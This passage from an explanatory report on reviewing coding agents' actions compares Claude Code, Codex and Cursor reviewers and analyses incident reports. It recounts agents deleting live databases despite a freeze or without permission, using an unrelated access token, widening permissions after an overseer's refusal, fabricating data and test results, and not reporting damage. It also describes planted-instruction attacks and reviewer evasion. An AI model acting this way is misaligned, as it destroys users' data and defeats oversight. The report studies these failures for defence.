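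OpenAI bases its claim that Auto-review stops for people about 200 times less often on this comparison. The comparison measures convenience, and a reviewer that approved everything would score even better. OpenAI's safety figures come from synthetic cases. The reviewer caught 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of attempts to run untrusted code or send data out that were caused by planted instructions. Adding planted instructions to delete or tamper with data lowered the second figure to 90.2%. Trębacz and colleagues say most of the extra misses were actions not serious enough to block, often in the researchers' own judgement.

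The 99.1% approval rate on real requests doesn't give an exact false-positive rate, because the researchers compared Auto-review's decisions with users' approvals, and some users may have approved actions they should have refused. The researchers also found attacks that misled the reviewer, and they warn that it can't protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions. Such a model could make a harmless-looking request or do its damage inside the sandbox.

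### Cursor's reviewer

*Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* (Gomes and McPeak) describes a smaller model that reviews actions not already covered by Cursor's sandbox or its lists of permitted commands. The model can open the project's files before deciding, so it can read a script instead of judging only the command that runs it. Cursor blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and about 7% of conversations have at least one interruption.

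Cursor built its test from about 12 hours of employees' sessions, which it reduced to 6,122 labelled examples, and added synthetic cases of agents reading secrets or changing live data. It ran cases repeatedly to find those where the reviewer's decision varied. When the reviewer gave a split result, such as allowing an action six times and blocking it four times, the rules were usually unclear. Gomes and McPeak report how often the reviewer intervenes, but not how often it missed a dangerous action or blocked a harmless one.

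### Why the products can't be ranked

The published results look comparable, but the three companies tested different things.

| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review | Cursor Auto-review |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it reviews | Most actions except reading and edits inside the project | Requests to go beyond the sandbox | Actions that the sandbox and permitted lists don't cover |
| Result on ordinary work | 0.4% of harmless actions blocked | 99.1% of requests approved | About 4% of reviewed actions blocked |
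| Result on dangerous actions | 17% of 52 real ones missed; 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic ones missed | 9.7% of synthetic overeager actions missed | No figure |

When a sandbox handles more of the harmless work, a larger share of the requests that reach the reviewer are risky, so the same reviewer would block a higher percentage of them. Cursor's 4% therefore doesn't mean that its reviewer is stricter than OpenAI's. The percentage also depends on what is counted. In OpenAI's illustration, the seven denials are about 1% of the reviewed requests but 0.07% of all actions.

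Miss rates vary even more with the choice of test. Auto mode alone has missed 5.7%, 7%, 11%, 17% and 81% of dangerous actions in different tests, partly because Anthropic changed it between some of them. That range is much larger than the difference between Anthropic's 17%, measured on real actions, and OpenAI's 9.7%, measured on cases that OpenAI generated.

Running both products on the same tasks would help compare them, but it isn't simple. Wu and colleagues left out Codex because most of the harm in their tasks comes from actions inside the project, which Codex's reviewer never receives. Changing the sandbox to send those actions to the reviewer would mean testing a different product.

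Anthropic commissioned one shared test from Trajectory Labs, which tried 72 situations with planted instructions ten times each. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review. However, only 0.09% succeeded against the Claude models with no reviewer, so nearly all of their resistance came from the models themselves. Codex's rate without Auto-review was 19.03%, but that mode also removes the sandbox, so Auto-review may not account for the whole difference. The test is therefore better evidence about GPT-5.6 Sol and the Claude models than about the two reviewers.

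Despite the perfect score, the true failure rate may be above zero. If the 720 attempts were independent, the rule of three would put it below about 0.4%. But the ten attempts at each situation are likely to end alike, and if only the 72 situations counted, the limit would be about 4%. Trajectory Labs had not tested the new version of Auto-review that OpenAI released shortly before Anthropic published the comparison.

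### OpenAI's code reviewer

Reviewers usually check whether finished code is correct during pull request review, before the changes are merged, which is a separate step from approving an agent's commands. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) describes a Codex reviewer that reviews every pull request at OpenAI. By October 2025, it was also reviewing more than 100,000 pull requests a day for other organisations.

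OpenAI trained this reviewer to give fewer but more reliable warnings, because programmers ignore a tool that often raises false alarms. A comment is worth making when

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

is above zero. Suppose a correct warning saves an hour, checking any warning takes five minutes, and a wrong one wastes another ten. The reviewer should then speak up if it is more than about 21% sure. If a correct warning would save only ten minutes, it should be at least 75% sure. OpenAI accepted that this approach would miss some real defects. Giving the reviewer access to the whole project, and the ability to run code, improved both sides of the trade-off compared with showing it only the changes.

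The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex. Authors changed the code in response to 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on human-written pull requests. Trębacz and colleagues conclude that the reviewer works about equally well on both. But a comment that leads to a change isn't necessarily right, especially since authors often used Codex to make the change, and the figures don't count defects the reviewer missed.

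In another test, OpenAI gave the reviewer less computing time and measured how many known defects it still found. Its performance fell faster on code written by Codex than on code written by people. Codex and the reviewer run on the same underlying model, so correlated errors could explain the difference, but the defects in the two kinds of code may also differ in difficulty. An earlier AI reviewer had found the known defects and people had confirmed them, so the test can't measure how many defects AI reviewers miss altogether. OpenAI warns teams not to treat a review without comments as a guarantee.

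### AI-written code on GitHub

Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, identified about 2.8 million pull requests that agents wrote in public GitHub projects between January 2024 and April 2026. An identifiable AI product had reviewed 248,641 (8.8%) of them. The number of pull requests reviewed this way grew from about 100 in the first quarter of 2025 to more than 80,000 in the third quarter.

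In 84% of the reviewed cases, at least one reviewer was the same product that had written the code. GitHub Copilot's pull requests, for example, mostly went to Copilot. This is a concern if the writer and reviewer make the same mistakes, but the figure doesn't measure how similar they were, because one product can use several models and different products can share one. Three of the four products that both wrote and reviewed code left more comments, on average, on their own work. The difference was small for most pull requests, and the number of comments doesn't show whether they were useful.

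People still take part in many reviews. In projects that had pull requests from both agents and people, *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that 71% of the agents' pull requests had a recorded review. Agents alone did 58% of these reviews, people alone did 8%, and both took part in the rest. For human-written pull requests, people alone did 25%. The 71% is far higher than Selvanayagam and Ghaleb's 8.8% partly because it counts reviews by people, and partly because the studies chose different projects and identified AI reviewers differently.

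A person who takes part in discussing an agent's pull request isn't always an independent reviewer. About 26% of people's comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent, compared with under 2% on human-written ones. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the submitter was the only human participant in 40.1% of agents' pull requests, compared with 21.5% of human-written ones. Half of the agents' pull requests had no review comments, compared with 37.9% of human-written ones. Review of agents' code became more common over time, but review by a second person increased only modestly.

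In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), Zhong and colleagues analysed 278,790 review conversations and found that people went through 11.8% more rounds when reviewing AI-written code. The reviewers may have been more careful, or the code may have needed more correction. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (2026) found fewer signs of poor reviewing when only people reviewed a pull request than in most arrangements that involved AI. However, projects used AI reviewers for different kinds of changes, so the difference may not be due to the reviewers.

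None of these GitHub studies measured how many defects the reviews missed. Researchers could measure this by tracking accepted changes for several months and counting the defects found later, or by planting known defects in code before review. The first method would miss defects that nobody noticed, and the second would need the projects' cooperation, because planted defects that passed review would otherwise reach their users.

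## Usage records and incident reports

A reviewer can stop an action only if the agent has to ask for approval first, and users can often turn that requirement off. Companies that run agents can count how often their users turn it off. Incident reports describe some of what has gone wrong with approval on and with it off.

### How much users let Claude Code do alone

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses two sets of records from late 2025 and early 2026. The first is a sample of 998,481 tool calls (single actions such as running a command or sending a message) made by agents that Anthropic's customers had built on its models. Anthropic could see the context of each call but could not group the calls into sessions. The second set comes from Claude Code, where Anthropic could follow whole sessions. For privacy reasons, a Claude model classified the records and Anthropic's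 staff did not read them.

Claude Code asked for approval of each action by default, but users could switch to full auto-approval. Anthropic had not yet released auto mode, so these sessions had no automatic reviewer either. Users with fewer than 50 sessions chose full auto-approval about 20% of the time, and those with about 750 sessions chose it more than 40% of the time. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is the work the agent does before it next stops), compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions.

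The agent also stops on its own to ask questions. It did this more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it stopped more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic regards these stops as a form of oversight, but warns that the agent may ask unnecessary questions or ask at the wrong moments. The most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while 11% of stops were to get approval or confirmation before acting.

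Among the customers' agents, about 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible. If that is right, a rule requiring approval for every irreversible action would interrupt people about once in 125 actions. But the 0.8% figure is an average over very different kinds of work, and nearly half of the calls were for software engineering. An agent that pays refunds would need approval far more often. Anthropic also estimated that a person was involved in some way in 73% of calls. It treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds, because the classifier sometimes wrongly labeled calls as involving a person.

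### Better-aimed supervision or less of it

Anthropic's preferred explanation is that new users approve each step and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This would be a sensible use of attention, because people review long series of prompts poorly.

The same figures also fit a less reassuring explanation, in which users tire of prompts, turn them off, and then interrupt more because more of the agent's mistakes get through. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%) or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Some of those corrections may have prevented harm, but Anthropic doesn't mention dangerous actions in any of the five reasons it lists. Anthropic notes that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, and that the default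 settings push new users towards approving each step.

The experienced users were also unusually heavy users. The analysis included only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study came out in February had averaged about five a day. These people may have wanted to give the agent more autonomy from the start, in which case the rise from 20% to 40% partly reflects who kept using the product.

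An interruption rate of 9% doesn't show which turns people interrupted, so it isn't enough to determine which of the two explanations is right. If harmful turns are rare, a user who interrupts 9% of all turns could stop nearly every harmful one, or only about 9% of them if they interrupt at random. To determine which explanation is right, Anthropic would need to know how many harmful actions users stopped before they took effect, with and without auto-approval, on similar tasks. It could start by comparing the same person's interruptions in both kinds of session. A stronger test would be to assign auto-approval at random and plant harmless imitations of dangerous actions, as its vendor did in the experiment with paid testers.

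*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents, offers some evidence for each explanation. In support of Anthropic's view, 57% said they watch the agent's output and intervene when needed. However, 64% said they often approve at least one type of action without close review. That share was only slightly lower among developers who carefully review most or all of the agent's code (61%) than among the rest (67%).

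Wu, Wermke and colleagues found no sign that developers who gave agents more autonomy made up for it elsewhere, as might be expected if experienced users were redirecting their attention. These developers tended to approve more actions without close review and did not use more safeguards. The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general.

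The survey also suggests that permission tiers, which depend on the task, do not match how people grant autonomy. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in autonomy, while differences between activities, such as testing and planning, explained only 2.1%. Developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents were also more likely to approve actions without close review. Of these developers, 70% often did so for some type of action, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after adjusting for how much each person used agents.

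### 290 reports of damaged files

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studies how coding agents misuse their access to files, using 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 205 came from the issue pages of GitHub projects, and the rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and a US government database of security flaws. The study excluded duplicates and cases in which the user had asked for the destructive action. Of the 290 reports, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness without showing damage.

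The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand to develop their categories. An AI agent then labelled all 290, and they reviewed its work. Many reports had more than one cause.

| Where the cause lay | Reports | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Software around the model | 218 | A rule blocked one way of deleting a file but not another |
| Model | 168 | An agent told to delete only the files it had created deleted all the project's code |
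| User's review | 105 | A user approved a script without being able to see what it would do |

In 80 of the 105 reports that involved user review, the user had approved actions in advance, often by turning off all prompts. In 31, the prompt did not give the user enough information to judge the action. Six reports involved both problems. A prompt usually shows a command but not its effect. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points out that a developer has to judge both what an operation will do and whether it fits the task. Prompts would not have prevented all 80 cases, since paid testers blocked only about one in seven dangerous commands when asked.

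Of the reports that made clear whether the user could recover the files, 40% described at least some permanent loss, and another 29% described a recovery that took substantial effort. In 68% of the reports that recorded how the agent reacted, it carried on as though nothing had gone wrong, so a company can't count on an agent to report the damage it does.

Zhong, Liao and colleagues propose changing the file system instead of adding prompts. Their software, YoloFS, keeps an agent's changes separate until the user accepts them, shows the agent what each command changed, and asks the user for permission only before the agent accesses sensitive files. In tests on 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, the agent noticed and undid the damage in eight, and the user could still reject the changes in the other three. On 112 routine tasks, the agent succeeded as often as it did without YoloFS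 and needed less user involvement. Like running a command in an isolated copy of a project, this approach cannot reverse a payment or a password leak.

### Why the reports give causes but no rates

Claude Code appears in 97 of the 290 reports and Cursor in 37. Claude Code may have more users, or users who are more likely to file a report, so these counts do not show that it is more dangerous. The reports do not include the number of sessions in which each product could have caused damage, which would be needed to calculate a rate.

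The 80 reports involving auto-approval, 28% of the total, have the same problem. If users auto-approve in 28% of all sessions, auto-approval is no more common in the reports than in ordinary use. If they do so in only 10% of sessions, reports are more than three times as frequent with auto-approval as without it. Anthropic's figures of 20% to 40% can't be used as the overall rate because they cover one product, while the reports cover thirteen.

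People also choose which events to make public. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) compiles 487 records of agent failures and security flaws. Among the records in which a generative AI agent acted, real harm occurred in 8% of those for systems that needed approval and 54% of those for fully autonomous systems. The researchers show that this difference is not strong evidence for requiring approval.

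Security researchers who report a flaw usually demonstrate it without hurting anyone, while failures in ordinary use tend to become public because they did damage. In the whole registry, only 5 of the 285 records from researchers involved real harm, compared with 179 of the other 202. Two records in the group of systems that needed approval did not come from researchers, compared with 33 in the fully autonomous group. The difference in harm between the two groups therefore largely reflects where the records came from. Kumar and colleagues compare their registry to NASA's collection of voluntary reports about aviation safety, which can't be used to estimate how often problems occur either.

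Collecting more reports does not solve this. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) analyses 695 incidents from two public databases, but even a collection that large leaves out the sessions in which nothing went wrong. Reports are more useful for finding what tests have missed. The registry contains 92 failures that involved no attacker, whereas all 1,054 cases in InjecAgent, a benchmark for planted instructions, involve one. The following three incidents also involved no attacker.

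### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was trying out Replit's coding agent. He had declared a freeze and told the agent not to go ahead without human approval. According to Fortune (2025), the agent still deleted a live database with information on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

The agent could do this because it had access to the live database while working on development. Public accounts describe the freeze as an instruction rather than a limit enforced by software, so the agent could delete the data without Lemkin's approval. Replit was in a better position to prevent the loss. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote in a post quoted by NDTV that the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible". He said that Replit had begun automatically separating development databases from live ones, and he promised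 Lemkin a refund and an investigation.

Vanlightly recounts that Lemkin got his data back, contrary to early accounts, by trying a restore that the agent had told him was impossible. According to Replit's documentation, quoted by The Stack, restoring an earlier version also reverses database changes. Lemkin complained that the agent had produced fake data and false test results too. Its widely quoted explanation that it had "panicked" therefore deserves little weight. A model's account of its own behaviour is more generated text, and this model had already been wrong about the restore, which Lemkin could check.

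### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes booking software for car rental companies. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, its founder, Crane, describes giving a routine task to a Cursor agent running on Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was supposed to be working in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. When it ran into a problem with login details, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume that held the live database at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data.

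Nobody had given the agent permission to delete anything, but it found an access token in an unrelated file and used it. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but the token also allowed deletions across the whole account. Railway's software carried out the deletion request without asking for confirmation, and the deletion took nine seconds. Crane had set safety rules for the project, and Cursor advertised protections against destructive actions, but neither stopped the agent.

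In Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab agrees with Crane on the main events but disputes two points. Crane wrote that Railway did not offer tokens with narrower permissions. Abdelwahab replies that it did, including tokens for a single project or environment, but concedes that this choice was not obvious when creating a token. Crane also wrote that the backups had disappeared with the volume, leaving only a three-month-old copy. According to Abdelwahab, Railway keeps separate backups for disasters, and the customer's own backups only appeared to be unavailable. Railway restored the data, as Crane confirmed on 27 April in a post quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*.

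PocketOS could have prevented the deletion by keeping the token where the agent couldn't read it, Cursor by requiring approval, and Railway by delaying the deletion, as it already did for customers who used its website. Railway has since applied the same 48-hour delay to requests from software and said it would review how it presents the different tokens. The delay makes deletion reversible, which would move it to a lower permission tier. But it does not reduce what any token permits, so an agent that finds a broad one can still use it for other things. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part in the incident.

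### A university laboratory, 2026

The third incident occurred at a university laboratory that ran six agents. Cuadros and Maiga (2026) reconstruct it from the system's logs in *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent*. The main agent, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, could run any command and start sub-agents. An oversight agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, reviewed the other agents' work.

The head of the laboratory asked both agents about a software tool. The main agent recommended installing it immediately, the oversight agent objected, and the head decided against it. The oversight agent told the main agent to stand down, and the main agent acknowledged the message. Six hours later, the head forwarded an article about the same tool for discussion. During the conversation, the head wrote "continué", meaning that the agent should keep talking. The agent treated this as approval and began the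 installation.

Over about twelve minutes, each time a step failed, the agent tried another that needed wider permissions. It installed 107 unauthorized components and overwrote the list of its 17 original skills. It also tried to run a command as the system's administrator, but the computer's permissions blocked it. The head then noticed and told the agent to stop. About 18 hours after the incident, the oversight agent found and removed one unauthorized package, but it missed the 107 components and the damaged list. A detailed investigation uncovered those days later.

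The oversight agent was right to refuse, but it could only send a message. Cuadros and Maiga recommend enforcing such refusals in software, requiring agents to obtain fresh authorization before using wider permissions, and checking the full system after any incident. They do not claim that the article caused the failure. The agent had wanted to install the tool before it read the article, and its instructions told it both to ask when uncertain and to be resourceful before asking. A single case can't show which of these mattered most.

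### When one agent acts through another

None of these three incidents involved an agent getting around its own limits by persuading another agent with wider permissions to act for it. The clearest examples come from laboratories, such as the search agent that tried to get a smart-lock agent to open a door. Ji and colleagues found that a planted instruction in something the first agent reads can make it pass on the same request, even if it is not malicious.

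The second agent is then a confused deputy, using its own authority to carry out a request from elsewhere. Software outside both models can fix this by checking whether whoever started the request also has that authority.

The lack of public reports does not show that such failures are rare in ordinary use. The harmful action appears in the second agent's records, so an investigator needs records from both agents to find where the request began. In a survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, only 20% of developers said they log or audit what their agents do.
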